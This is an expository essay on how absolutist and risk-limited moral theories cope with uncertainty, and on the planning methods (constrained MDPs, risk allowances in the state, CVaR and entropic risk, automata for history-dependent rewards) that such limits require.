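Absolutist moral theories forbid certain kinds of act however much good they would do. Elizabeth Anscombe, for instance, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that such theories cannot handle uncertainty about whether an act is of the forbidden kind. A ban on every act that has any chance of being wrong would rule out almost everything, since almost any act might break a promise one has forgotten. Limiting the ban to acts that are certain to be wrong would leave almost nothing forbidden. The remaining option is to forbid acts whose probability of being wrong is above some threshold between these extremes.

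In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) describes the two-skier case that Jackson and Smith use against such a limit. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The bystander's moral theory requires killing someone who attacks others deliberately, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers them unknowingly.

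Suppose each skier has an independent 5% chance of being innocent, and the theory permits up to a 5% chance of shooting an innocent person. Each shot is within the limit, so the bystander ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, so the bystander ought not to shoot both.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) extends the argument to every theory on which some reason outweighs any quantity of a lesser good. Huemer thinks such theories should satisfy a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases such as one where cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it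 off. A planner who settles each choice separately relies on a very similar principle.

Limits can also make two acts right together when each would be wrong alone. Suppose that producing an artistic masterpiece matters more than any amount of poverty relief, provided that the chance of success is at least 5%. A donor has $20,000, and two artists each need $10,000, which would give each a 4.9% chance of producing a masterpiece. If the donor considers each gift separately, the money should go to the poor. But funding both artists gives a 9.6% chance of at least one masterpiece, so the donor should support both.

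### Applying the limit to combinations

The contradiction disappears if the limit covers combinations of acts as well as single ones. The philosopher Patrick Hawley proposed eliminating every option that exceeds the limit, including combined options, and then choosing among the rest. Under this rule, the bystander may shoot only one skier.

This makes the choices depend on each other. Suppose the first skier threatens ten people and the second threatens twelve. The best plan is to let the first skier pass and shoot the second. A bystander who considers the first shot by itself will take it, and must then let twelve people die. To plan correctly, the bystander has to look ahead, and the state when the second skier arrives has to record whether the bystander shot the first.

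Sometimes every available option exceeds the risk limit. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, imagines thirty patients who each need one of two drugs. For each patient, drug A has a 90% chance of being the right one, and the wrong one causes harm. Giving everyone drug A has a 96% chance of harming at least one patient, and any other assignment is riskier. Even a rule that allows a 95% chance of harming someone therefore forbids every option, although giving everyone drug A is clearly best.

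Huemer's main objection is that a whole-course limit would forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large society. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 5%, and a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or 0.005%, which is far stricter than any real standard of proof. If every defendant had exactly that chance of being innocent, the combined risk would still exceed 5% at the 1,026th conviction.

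### Limits for each potential victim

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend the limit by basing it on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier could object to being shot if the chance that he was innocent were above 5%. But neither skier individually bears the 9.75% chance that at least one of them is innocent, so neither can object to it, and the bystander may shoot both. A court system is also permissible on this view because it exposes each person to only a small risk of wrongful punishment, even though it will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

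This reply works best when each act endangers someone different. Lee-Stronach describes a patient who needs three drugs for three conditions. If each drug has an independent 4% chance of harming the patient, each is within a 5% limit, but the whole treatment has an 11.5% chance of causing harm. To apply the limit to the patient rather than to each drug, the planner needs a running total of the risk to that patient. With many potential victims, the state must include a total for each, much as a fair planner needs a total of what each person has received.

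Some courses of action also seem wrong even though no particular person faces much risk. In one of Huemer's examples, a soldier in a just war can end it in two ways, both of which would save far more lives than they take. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit on risk is 10% for each potential victim, he must not shoot the brother but may destroy the city.

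*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) describes a driver whose car will release a virus if he drives to buy running shoes. Exactly one person in the world is vulnerable to the virus at any moment, but it moves so fast that it will almost certainly reach a vulnerable person within an hour. Each person's chance of dying is about one in seven billion, but the driver should obviously stay at home.

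Tenenbaum argues that imposing a risk is wrong because of the harm it may cause. If the harm occurs, a particular person suffers it, and the driver could foresee that someone would. This shows that a limit on the risk to each person cannot be the only limit, though individual objections may still be relevant.

### Finite weights and values with a ceiling

Huemer thinks the simplest solution is to give up absolute priorities. If an act that is certain to be wrong has a finite weight $W$ against it, then an act with a probability $p$ of being wrong can have a weight of $p \times W$ against it. Suppose that killing an innocent person is as bad as failing to save 100 lives. A shot that saves 10 lives but has a 5% chance of killing an innocent person has a weight of 5 lives against it. Two such shots save 20 lives and have a weight of 10 lives against them.

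The verdict on the two shots now always agrees with the verdicts on each shot. Harms and benefits simply add, so optimal substructure holds and the bystander needs no record of earlier shots. But the theory is no longer absolutist, because it would permit killing someone known to be innocent to save more than 100 people. Huemer accepts this and points out that rights could still be so important that only extreme circumstances would outweigh them.

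Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate an absolute priority, such as always saving a life rather than preventing any number of mild headaches. In his thesis, Lee-Stronach examines a version in which each further headache cured adds less value than the one before, and the total never reaches the value of a life. If saving a life is worth 10, a 1% chance of saving one is worth 0.1. A donation that is certain to cure many headaches, with a total value of 5, is therefore better than that chance, even though no number of cures is better than saving a life for certain.

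The same idea applies to a series of skiers. Suppose that killing an innocent person has a value of −10. Saving the first group is worth 4.5, and saving each further group is worth half as much as saving the one before, so the total always stays below 9. No number of rescues can therefore justify killing someone known to be innocent. But a 5% risk of killing an innocent person has a value of only −0.5. Saving each of the first four groups outweighs that risk (4.5, 2.25, 1.13 and 0.56), so the bystander should shoot the first four skiers. Saving the fifth group is worth only 0.28, so the bystander should not shoot the fifth.

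This limits the total risk without anyone having to choose a threshold. But the value of each rescue depends on how many came before, so the state has to include that number. In Lee-Stronach's version of the problem, a donor who has already paid for many headache cures receives another $1,000 to give away. If the earlier cures count, a second donation to the same cause is worth only about 0.001, and the 1% chance of saving a life is better. If they don't count, the second donation is worth 5 again.

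Neither ignoring earlier cures nor always counting them works in every case. If earlier cures never count, a donor does more good by paying in monthly instalments than by giving the same amount at once, even though the same headaches go away. If they always count, and the state of the world matters rather than the donor's own record, every headache anyone has ever cured bears on today's donation. Lee-Stronach says the approach needs a principled account of when to evaluate acts separately and when together.

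### Which acts belong together

Tarsney proposes evaluating only single choices. A combination of choices has no risk limit of its own and is permissible if its parts are. The bystander may shoot both skiers because each shot is permissible on its own. This preserves optimal substructure completely, but it means that no number of acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

The view also needs a way to count choices. Jackson and Smith ask what happens if the bystander could kill both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney replies that this still involves two choices, because the bystander decides separately whether each skier dies, even if one movement of the finger carries out both decisions.

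But suppose the *only* way to save anyone is to kill both skiers with one bullet. This is a single choice with a 9.75% risk, so the theory forbids it. The bystander would have to let twenty people die, even though the theory would have permitted the same shot if separate shots had also been possible. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive, and admits that the proposal may fail because it has no worked-out way to individuate choices.

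Ignoring small risks also requires deciding what counts as one act. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) discusses ignoring sufficiently improbable possibilities, which would let absolutist theories give guidance under risk. But someone who ignores an independent 1% risk in each of 100 acts has ignored a 63% risk overall.

Tenenbaum rejects the assumption that moral rules should multiply values by probabilities. He holds that these rules apply to intentional acts, and that risk changes what kind of act a person is performing. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, with different rules. Probability alone does not determine the kind. A bad driver who is an even worse shot might be more likely to kill someone by driving him home than by shooting at him from ten metres, but only the shooting counts as endangering him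 in the morally relevant sense.

What a person can do intentionally also depends on what they know. If the rule permits killing only deliberate attackers, a bystander who knows that both skiers are deliberate attackers may shoot both, and a bystander who does not know this may shoot neither. The rule sets no numerical limit that the two shots could together exceed. But the difficulty returns in a long war, where a soldier might know at each shot that the target is an attacker, and also know that he will probably make a mistake at some point in the war.

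Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act is permissible. An office worker brings a dog to work, where one unidentified colleague has a severe allergy. The colleague will have a reaction only if the lift breaks down with both of them inside. Suppose the chance of this is one in 100,000 on each ride. If the office worker takes four rides a day for 250 days, the risk is about 1%. If the same person becomes the lift operator and takes 400 rides a day over the same period, the risk is 63%. Only the office worker could call a reaction a tragic coincidence.

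A series of risky acts can differ morally from a single act with the same total risk. Firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in six chambers, has a 66.5% chance of firing a bullet, almost the same as firing one revolver with four bullets. Tenenbaum sees no moral difference between these two cases. But setting up a court system is a different act from conducting a trial and has its own aims, so different rules can apply to it. This explains why a society may have courts that will sometimes convict innocent people. The explanation is less helpful in unfamiliar cases, because one first has to decide whether the series is a different kind of act from the individual acts in it.

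The lift operator's case is harder for a planner than a numerical limit on total risk. With such a limit, the state can record how much risk is still allowed at each point. Tenenbaum thinks a few exceptions to a policy of leaving the dog at home would be acceptable, but no particular ride makes the pattern wrong. A record of past rides therefore does not determine whether the next one is permissible.

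### Whose risks count, and for how long

A limit on total risk must also specify whose acts count toward the total. If other people's acts count, each conviction by any jury raises the standard of proof for all later juries. If only a juror's own acts count, Huemer points out, jurors need different standards for the same defendant. One juror might need to be 95% sure of guilt, while another, who once helped convict someone with a 4% chance of innocence, might need to be 99% sure. Either rule makes the verdict depend on facts unrelated to the defendant.

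The juror's earlier conviction may have been correct, in which case the risk harmed nobody. A plan's stability depends on whether such risks still count toward the limit. Suppose a company may expose a town to a total risk of at most 5% in a year, and each test of its equipment has a 3% chance of causing a serious leak. Two tests would have a combined risk of 5.9%, so in January the company plans only one. That test causes no leak. If past risks no longer count, a second test is now within the limit, since the remaining risk is only 3%. A company that reasons this way every month will run twelve tests, with a total risk of 31%.

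If the first test still counts, the company keeps to its plan. The remaining risk $q$ can then be at most about 2.1%, because $0.03 + 0.97q$ must not exceed 0.05. The problem resembles Benjamin's request for a second coin toss, since he also wanted the mother to ignore a chance that had already been resolved.

One argument for ignoring past risks that caused no harm is that the first test can no longer hurt anyone, and a second company with the same equipment and no earlier tests would be free to go ahead. But if the allowance is renewed every time nothing goes wrong, a limit on the whole series of acts becomes little more than a limit on each act. A compromise is to count past risks only when the same people bear the next one. The townspeople have already borne a 3% risk and can object to another, whereas a new defendant has borne none of the risk from a juror's earlier trials. This compromise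 fits limits based on individual objections, but it shares their weakness when someone will almost certainly be harmed and nobody can say who.

A limit on the chance of at least one harm creates a different problem when a past risk did cause harm. Suppose the bystander learns, after shooting the first skier, whether that skier was innocent. A plan to shoot the second skier only if the first was innocent has a total risk of 5%, because the second shot happens only if an innocent person has already died. A plan to shoot the second skier only if the first was guilty has a risk of 9.75%. A 5% limit would therefore allow the bystander to continue after a fatal mistake but not after a justified shot. Limiting the expected number of innocent deaths removes this anomaly, since the second shot then counts in both plans. The expected numbers are 0.0525 and 0.0975, both above a limit of 0.05.

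## Optimising under a limit on total risk

After setting a limit on the total risk of a course of action, an agent still has to find the best plan within it. Suppose the total chance of causing harm may not exceed 10%. The agent has a 50% chance of facing a choice between a bold act, which gains 10 but has a 20% chance of causing harm, and a cautious act, which gains 4 with no risk. Otherwise, there is nothing to gain and no risk of harm.

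| Act | Average gain, judged at the start | Chance of harm, judged at the start | Gain on arrival | Chance of harm on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5 | 10% | 10 | 20% |
| Cautious | 2 | 0% | 4 | 0% |

At the start, the bold plan is within the limit and has the higher average gain. But an agent who applies the same limit again on arrival has to be cautious. Tossing a coin between the acts would reduce the risk on arrival to 10%, with an average gain of 7, but this too departs from the original plan.

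Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a limit on total risk can leave only one optimal plan, and that plan can violate Bellman's principle. In his example, a process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. With probability one half, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a reward of 10 per step and a reward of 20 per step with 10% of the time in bad states. Choosing 20 would raise the overall average to 15%, so the agent has to plan for 10. But on reaching that choice, the agent knows the process has avoided the bad region, and since 10% is within the limit, 20 is now the better choice.

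In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) preserve a form of the principle by changing the limit along the way. The bad region uses 20%, so an overall average of 12.5% leaves only 5% for the other branch. Under that stricter limit, choosing 10 is still optimal when the agent arrives there. In the example of the bold act, the other branch uses nothing, which leaves 20% for the branch where the agent has to choose.

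This can make the limit very lax on unlikely branches. In another of their examples, a person wants to limit the average share of time spent broke to 30%. If their chance of winning a lottery is less than one in eleven, the best plan lets them squander everything if they win, because that branch is too unlikely to affect the average much.

Haviv preferred a limit that holds with probability one on every path. A plan meets such a limit at the start exactly when it meets the limit from every state it can reach. But in his example no plan meets such a limit, because the agent cannot prevent the process from entering the bad region. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions can influence. The agent could then choose the reward of 20 both at the start and on arrival. This removes the conflict, but it replaces the limit on total risk with separate limits on the branches.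 Someone who cares about the total must still take the other branch into account after it has failed to occur, as the mother does when she refuses a second coin toss.

### Carrying the remaining allowance

Backward induction works again if the state includes the remaining allowance. Let $V(s,d)$ be the highest average gain obtainable from state $s$ with an allowance of $d$ expected harms. Each act $a$ has a gain $r(s,a)$, an expected number of immediate harms $h(s,a)$, and probabilities $p(s')$ for the next state. The planner chooses an act and an allowance $d_{s'}$ for each possible next state:

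$$V(s,d) = \max_{a,\,d_{s'}} \left[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s')V(s',d_{s'})\right],$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s')d_{s'} \le d.$$

In the bold act example, at most one harm can occur, so the expected number of harms equals the chance of harm. The best division of the initial 10% gives a 20% allowance to the branch with the choice and none to the other branch. The allowance plays the same role as promised utility in the relief fund example.

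A simpler method deducts the risk of each act from a single allowance. The company that tests its equipment, for example, would have 2 of its 5 percentage points left after one test, which is not enough for another. This limit applies to every path separately, so it is stricter than a limit on the average. It would rule out the bold act, which uses 20% on a path where the allowance is 10%, and so would reduce the average gain from 5 to 2.

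Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a problem with this kind of limit, where the total loss must stay below a fixed value with probability one, can be turned into an ordinary Markov decision process. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, applied the idea to *safe reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns a task while respecting safety limits. Their method adds the remaining allowance to the state and replaces the normal cost of each step with a large penalty once the allowance falls below zero. They prove that the Bellman equation holds for any finite penalty. If the penalty is infinite, an optimal plan with a finite cost stays within the allowance with probability one.

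Because the method changes only the environment, it works with many learning algorithms. Sootla and colleagues tested three of them on swinging up a simulated pendulum, with five training runs each and 100 test trajectories per run. All three kept every trajectory within the allowance. They were compared with *Lagrangian* methods, which penalise risk and adjust the penalty until average risk is within the limit, and with constrained policy optimisation, which also limits the average. Both sometimes exceeded the allowance. In a double pendulum task, they met the average limit by being very safe from some starting positions and unsafe from others.

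Without the extra state variable, the agent in that task used less than its full allowance and performed worse. A policy trained with the variable on an allowance of 60 also did about as well on allowances of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those allowances. In a harder robot-navigation task, a few trajectories still exceeded the allowance, and the method's average performance was lower than that of the other methods, which regularly exceeded it. The method also does not prevent violations during training, and each additional limit adds another variable to the state.

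### Limiting how bad the worst cases are

A limit on the chance of harm treats one injury and a thousand deaths alike. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) also takes severity into account. It is roughly the average result over the worst given fraction $\alpha$ of cases. If $Z$ is the total result, with higher values better, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_b\left\{b - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(b-Z)^+]}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

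Here $b$ is a target, and $(b-Z)^+$ is the shortfall below it, or zero if the result reaches the target. The best $b$ is the value that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of results from the rest. The average result within that fraction is then $b$ minus the average shortfall within it.

Suppose a rescue team makes two trips. The first saves 0 or 10 people with equal probability. On the second, a safe route saves 4 people for certain, while a risky route saves 0 or 10 with equal probability. The team wants to maximise CVaR at a level of 75%, which is much higher than planners normally use but keeps the arithmetic short. Each plan has four equally likely totals, and its CVaR is the average of the worst three.

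| Second trip | Possible totals | CVaR at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 4, 4, 14, 14 | 7.33 |
| Always risky | 0, 10, 10, 20 | 6.67 |
| Risky after 0, safe after 10 | 0, 10, 14, 14 | 8.00 |
| Safe after 0, risky after 10 | 4, 4, 10, 20 | 6.00 |

The team should take the risky route only if the first trip saved nobody, even though the second trip is the same in either case. If it recalculates CVaR for the second trip alone, the safe route scores 4 and the risky one 3.33, so the team always takes the safe route and ends up with 7.33 instead of 8.

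*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) shows how to find the best plan by backward induction. "Average value at risk" is another name for CVaR. The planner maximises over both plans and targets, and can do this in either order, so can start by fixing a target $b$. The best plan for that target is the one that falls short of it by the least on average. The state then needs to include only the current situation and how much of the target remains.

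Suppose the target is 14. If the first trip saved nobody, the team needs all 14, and the expected shortfall is 10 on the safe route and 9 on the risky one. If the first trip saved 10, the team needs only 4 more, and the expected shortfall is 0 on the safe route and 2 on the risky one. The best plan takes the risky route in the first case and the safe route in the second. Its average shortfall is 4.5, so the formula gives 14 − 4.5/0.75 = 8. Repeating the calculation for other targets gives the following results.

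| Target $b$ | Best route after 0 | Best route after 10 | Expected shortfall | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safe | Either | 0 | 4.00 |
| 10 | Risky | Either | 2.5 | 6.67 |
| 14 | Risky | Safe | 4.5 | 8.00 |
| 20 | Risky | Risky | 10 | 6.67 |

The planner has to choose $b$ outside the recursion because the same overall target must apply in every branch. If the planner could choose a separate target for each branch, the team would take the safe route in both. The branches would then have values of 4 and 14, which average 9, but the plan's true CVaR is 7.33.

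After the first trip, the original plan still minimises the expected shortfall from the remaining target. Bäuerle and Ott therefore point out that an agent who expresses caution by choosing $b$ rather than $\alpha$ is dynamically consistent. They also give an example in which an optimal plan includes a needless cost. After the first step, half of the runs are in a state with an unavoidable cost of 1. In the other half, the agent can choose a cost of 0 or 0.5. At a level of 50%, only the first half counts, so a plan that chooses 0.5 is still optimal.

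Several methods use the same separation between an outer search and an inner recursion. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) learns values for many combinations of state and remaining budget, tries each starting budget, and follows the policy for the best one. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) applies a similar method to a broader class of risk measures by tracking the accumulated cost for each value of an outer parameter. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), where the system learns its rewards from human feedback, backward induction finds an optimal plan once the state includes the remaining target, and randomising cannot improve on that plan.

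Some problems don't require a running total. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) considers problems in which the only decision is when to stop, and the whole reward arrives at that moment. For a fixed $b$, the best decision therefore depends only on the time and the current state, though the planner still has to find the right $b$.

### Tracking the risk level instead

A planner could track the share of remaining outcomes that count as worst cases, instead of the remaining target. The best rescue plan has totals of 0, 10, 14 and 14. The worst three include both totals that follow a failed first trip, but only one of the two that follow a successful one. The risk level therefore rises from 75% to 100% after a failure and falls to 50% after a success. At 100%, CVaR is the plain average, so the risky route scores 5 and the safe one 4. At 50%, the risky route scores 0 and the safe one still scores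 4. So with these risk levels, the original plan remains best after either result.

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a general result of this kind by Godin. Under technical conditions, maximising CVaR at a fixed level is consistent with using a level that varies over time. But finding the right sequence of levels is difficult.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed a recursion that would find the levels and the plan together. It seemed to have two advantages. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, while a running total can be any number, and a single calculation would give the best plan for every starting level. They started from a formula by Pflug and Pichler. In the version for rewards, it is

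$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(Z\mid s).$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability of reaching state $s$, and $\zeta_s$ is the share of the worst cases that come from it. The shares add up to 1, and no state can contribute more cases than it has, so $\alpha\zeta_s \le p_s$. The minimum is over these shares, so it gives the worst result they allow. The formula is correct for any fixed plan. Chow and colleagues extended it by choosing the best act separately for each state and risk level before taking the minimum. They presented proofs that this gives an optimal plan, and many later papers built on their method.

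Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that it can fail however finely one divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, the agent reaches place A or place B with equal probability. At A, it can take a safe act worth 0 or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6. At B, it receives 10. The agent aims to maximise CVaR at a level of 50%.

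If the agent plays safe, the worst half of the cases are those at A, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of cases in which it loses 50 and 30% in which it gets 10 at B. CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14, so playing safe is best.

In the recursion, let $x$ be the share of the worst cases that come from A. Since $\alpha$ and the probability of A are both one half, $x$ is also the risk level at A. The safe act contributes $10 - 10x$. The gamble contributes $10 - 60x$ when $x$ is at most 0.4 and $90x - 50$ when $x$ is larger.

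| Share from A | Safe act | Gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

For a fixed plan, CVaR is the lowest number in that plan's column, which is 0 for the safe act and −14 for the gamble. But the recursion takes the lowest number in the last column, which is 4, a value that no plan achieves. The two acts tie at $x = 0.6$, so the recursion may select the gamble, whose true value is −14.

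The error comes from reversing the order of two choices. The minimum is like the move of an opponent who sees the agent's plan and then picks the shares that make it look worst. In the recursion, the opponent moves first, and the agent then chooses the best act for those shares. Methods that track a running total avoid this problem because both of their choices are maximisations, whose order does not matter. With a target of 0, for example, playing safe at A has no shortfall, and the formula gives the correct value of 0. With a target of 50, the agent gambles and the formula gives −30, so the outer search rejects that target.

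For the same reason, Hau and colleagues found that a recursion on risk levels does work for *value at risk*, the cut-off between the worst fraction of cases and the rest. Its formula contains a maximum over the shares instead of a minimum. But value at risk does not depend on how bad the cases beyond the cut-off are. At a level of 5%, it is the same for a 4% chance of ten deaths as for a 4% chance of a thousand. CVaR is the average of the values at risk at all levels up to $\alpha$. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) uses this connection to combine the two forms of the objective, which makes learning more efficient because the algorithm can learn from all its data, not just the worst cases.

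In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) attribute the failure to an inconsistency between risk levels and acts. In the counterexample, the recursion selects the safe act at A when the level there is below 60% and the gamble when it is above 60%. If the agent takes the safe act, all the worst cases come from A, so the true level there is 100%, but at that level the recursion would select the gamble. No assignment of levels fits both the worst cases and the act taken, so the recursion overestimates the plan's value.

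They also prove that a single policy based on the state and risk level cannot always be optimal for every starting level. In the example with A and B, the agent should play safe at a starting level of 35%. The worst 35% of cases all come from A, which contains half of all cases, so the level at A is 70%. At a starting level of 85%, the agent should gamble, which scores 11.8 against 4.1 for playing safe. The worst 85% leave out half of the cases in which the gamble succeeds, so the level at A is again 70%. The agent should therefore act differently at A for the two starting levels, even though its state and risk level are the same.

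In Godbout and Durand's own example, which adds a third act, starting risk levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to a level of 50% in the same state, but each requires a different act there. Godbout and Durand recommend training a policy for one chosen starting level, as methods with a running total already do. They still see practical advantages in tracking the risk level because it is bounded, and leave open whether one can always find an accurate version for a single starting level.

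### Applying the risk measure at every step

The CVaR of the total result is a *static* risk measure. A *nested* (or dynamic) risk measure instead works backwards from the last step, treating the value at each step as a guaranteed amount when evaluating the step before. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* derives dynamic programming equations for nested measures. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, prove that the Bellman equation holds for a broad class of them and that optimal policies exist that depend only on the current state.

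The recursion works because nested CVaR is a different objective from the original one. In the rescue example, nested CVaR at 75% values the safe route at 4 and the risky one at 3.33. The team therefore always chooses the safe route, for a value of 7.33. It never wants to revise this plan, but it gives up the plan worth 8 under the original objective.

Nested CVaR can be extremely cautious over many steps. Suppose each of ten independent steps has a 10% chance of causing one injury. The worst 10% of cases average about 2.8 injuries. Nested CVaR at 10% gives ten injuries, an outcome with a probability of one in ten billion, because it treats the injury at each step as certain.

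Chow and colleagues explain the difference between static and nested CVaR using an opponent who can make bad events more likely, and this explanation does not depend on the faulty recursion. Under static CVaR at 10%, the opponent can multiply the probability of a whole run by at most 10, whereas under nested CVaR the opponent can use a factor of 10 again at every step. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the static version is difficult because it restricts the opponent across all periods and states together, while the nested version has a simple Bellman equation.

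Almost no nested measures are *law-invariant*, so they can give different values to two plans with the same probabilities of each total. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 100. If the agent learns the result all at once, CVaR at 10% is −10. Now suppose the loss occurs only if two successive events both happen, each with a probability of 10%. The chance of the loss is still 1%, but nested CVaR is −100. A limit that uses a nested measure would therefore depend on when people learn about a risk as well as on how large it is.

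### Entropic risk

The *entropic risk measure* avoids this conflict. For a total $Z$ and a degree of caution $\lambda > 0$, its value is

$$\rho_\lambda(Z) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda Z}].$$

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) reviews this measure as part of a larger family of ways to combine expectation and risk. If the agent has already received $r$, then $e^{-\lambda(r+Z)} = e^{-\lambda r}e^{-\lambda Z}$. The earlier reward multiplies the expectation for every option by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking. Averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging all at once. The static and nested versions are therefore identical, and backward induction works without a running total.

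For example, if saving ten more people halves $e^{-\lambda Z}$, the risky route on the second trip multiplies this quantity by an average of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, which is equivalent to saving 4.15 people for certain. That is slightly better than the safe route, whether the first trip saved 0 or 10. The person who values each unit of a good half as much as the one before has preferences of the same form. If the agent discounts later rewards, the effective $\lambda$ shrinks by the discount factor at each step, so the agent becomes less cautious over time and the state may need to include the date.

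A related measure, *entropic value at risk*, adds a risk level $\alpha$ and chooses the best $\lambda$:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \sup_{\lambda>0}\left\{\rho_\lambda(Z) + \frac{\ln \alpha}{\lambda}\right\}.$$

Without discounting, a planner can fix $\lambda$, solve the rest by backward induction, and then search over $\lambda$, as with $b$ for CVaR. Tracking the risk level is even less reliable here. Hau and colleagues show that a published recursion that does this can give the wrong value even for a fixed plan.

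Entropic risk needs no memory because past gains and losses never change the agent's attitude to the next gamble. This makes it unsuitable for someone who thinks earlier risks should count against later ones. With a fixed $\lambda$, a company that has run eleven dangerous tests would judge the twelfth exactly as it judged the first.

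## Storing the morally relevant past in the state

Most of the values discussed so far require memory, although entropic risk does not. A fair planner stores what each person has received, a relief fund stores the utility it has promised, and a company with a limit on total risk stores its remaining allowance. Each of these records had to be worked out separately, but researchers have also developed general methods for deriving what the state must contain from a history-dependent value.

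### Which histories a planner can merge

Suppose that two histories $h$ and $h'$ end in the same state. A planner can treat them as one only if they agree on every comparison of what could follow. In symbols, for all lotteries $L$ and $M$ over the possible continuations,

$$h \cdot L \succsim h \cdot M \iff h' \cdot L \succsim h' \cdot M.$$

Histories that meet this condition are *equivalent* and form a class. They remain equivalent after any further step they share, because that step and whatever follows it were already among their possible continuations. The planner can therefore store only the history's class and update it at each step. If two classes were merged, the planner would get at least one comparison wrong, so it must keep all the classes distinct to cover every choice it might face. Under memorylessness, each state has only one class.

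Equivalent histories can differ in value. For example, a past mistake that lowers the total by 10 whatever the planner does next doesn't change which later choices are best.

For example, a tree surgeon is cutting branches above a footpath. At each step she can call out a warning, cut a branch or apologise. A cut is worth 5 and has a 20% chance of dropping a twig on a passer-by, whether or not she has called out. Her rule is to warn before each cut and to apologise immediately after hitting someone. Each breach of the rule counts as −6, and so does ending the day owing an apology.

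She needs three records. The table shows how each act changes them.

| Record | Warning | Cut that hits nobody | Cut that hits someone | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Warned | Clear (1 breach) | Apology owed (1 breach) | Clear |
| Warned | Warned | Clear | Apology owed | Warned |
| Apology owed | Warned (1 breach) | Clear (2 breaches) | Apology owed (2 breaches) | Clear |

A table like this describes a *finite automaton*, a device with a fixed number of internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Combining the record with the number of steps left gives an enlarged decision process, which backward induction can solve.

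| Steps left | Clear | Warned | Apology owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (no act helps) | 3.8 (cut) | 0 (apologise) |
| 2 | 3.8 (warn) | 5 (cut) | 0 (apologise) |
| 3 | 5 (warn) | 8.04 (cut) | 3.8 (apologise) |
| 4 | 8.04 (warn) | 9.76 (cut) | 5 (apologise) |

With three steps left and a warning given, for instance, cutting is worth 5 + 0.8 × 3.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.04. If she knew only the time, her best four-step plan would be to warn, cut, warn and cut. That plan is worth 7.6 instead of 8.04 because she never apologises.

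The three records belong to different classes because, with two steps left, cutting is better than warning if she has already warned, apologising is better if she owes an apology, and warning is better if her record is clear. She can forget everything else, including how many people she has hit and apologised to. If she thought that anyone who had hit three people should stop work for the day, she would also have to count the hits up to three.

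### From temporal logic to automata

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), gave a general way to find such records. They studied *decision processes with non-Markovian rewards*, in which the present state and act still determine the probabilities of the next state, but the reward can depend on the whole history. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it.

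The designer writes each reward condition in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since". An algorithm then labels each state with the information about the past that the planner needs. The enlarged process has the same probabilities and rewards as the original, so an optimal policy for one gives an optimal policy for the other.

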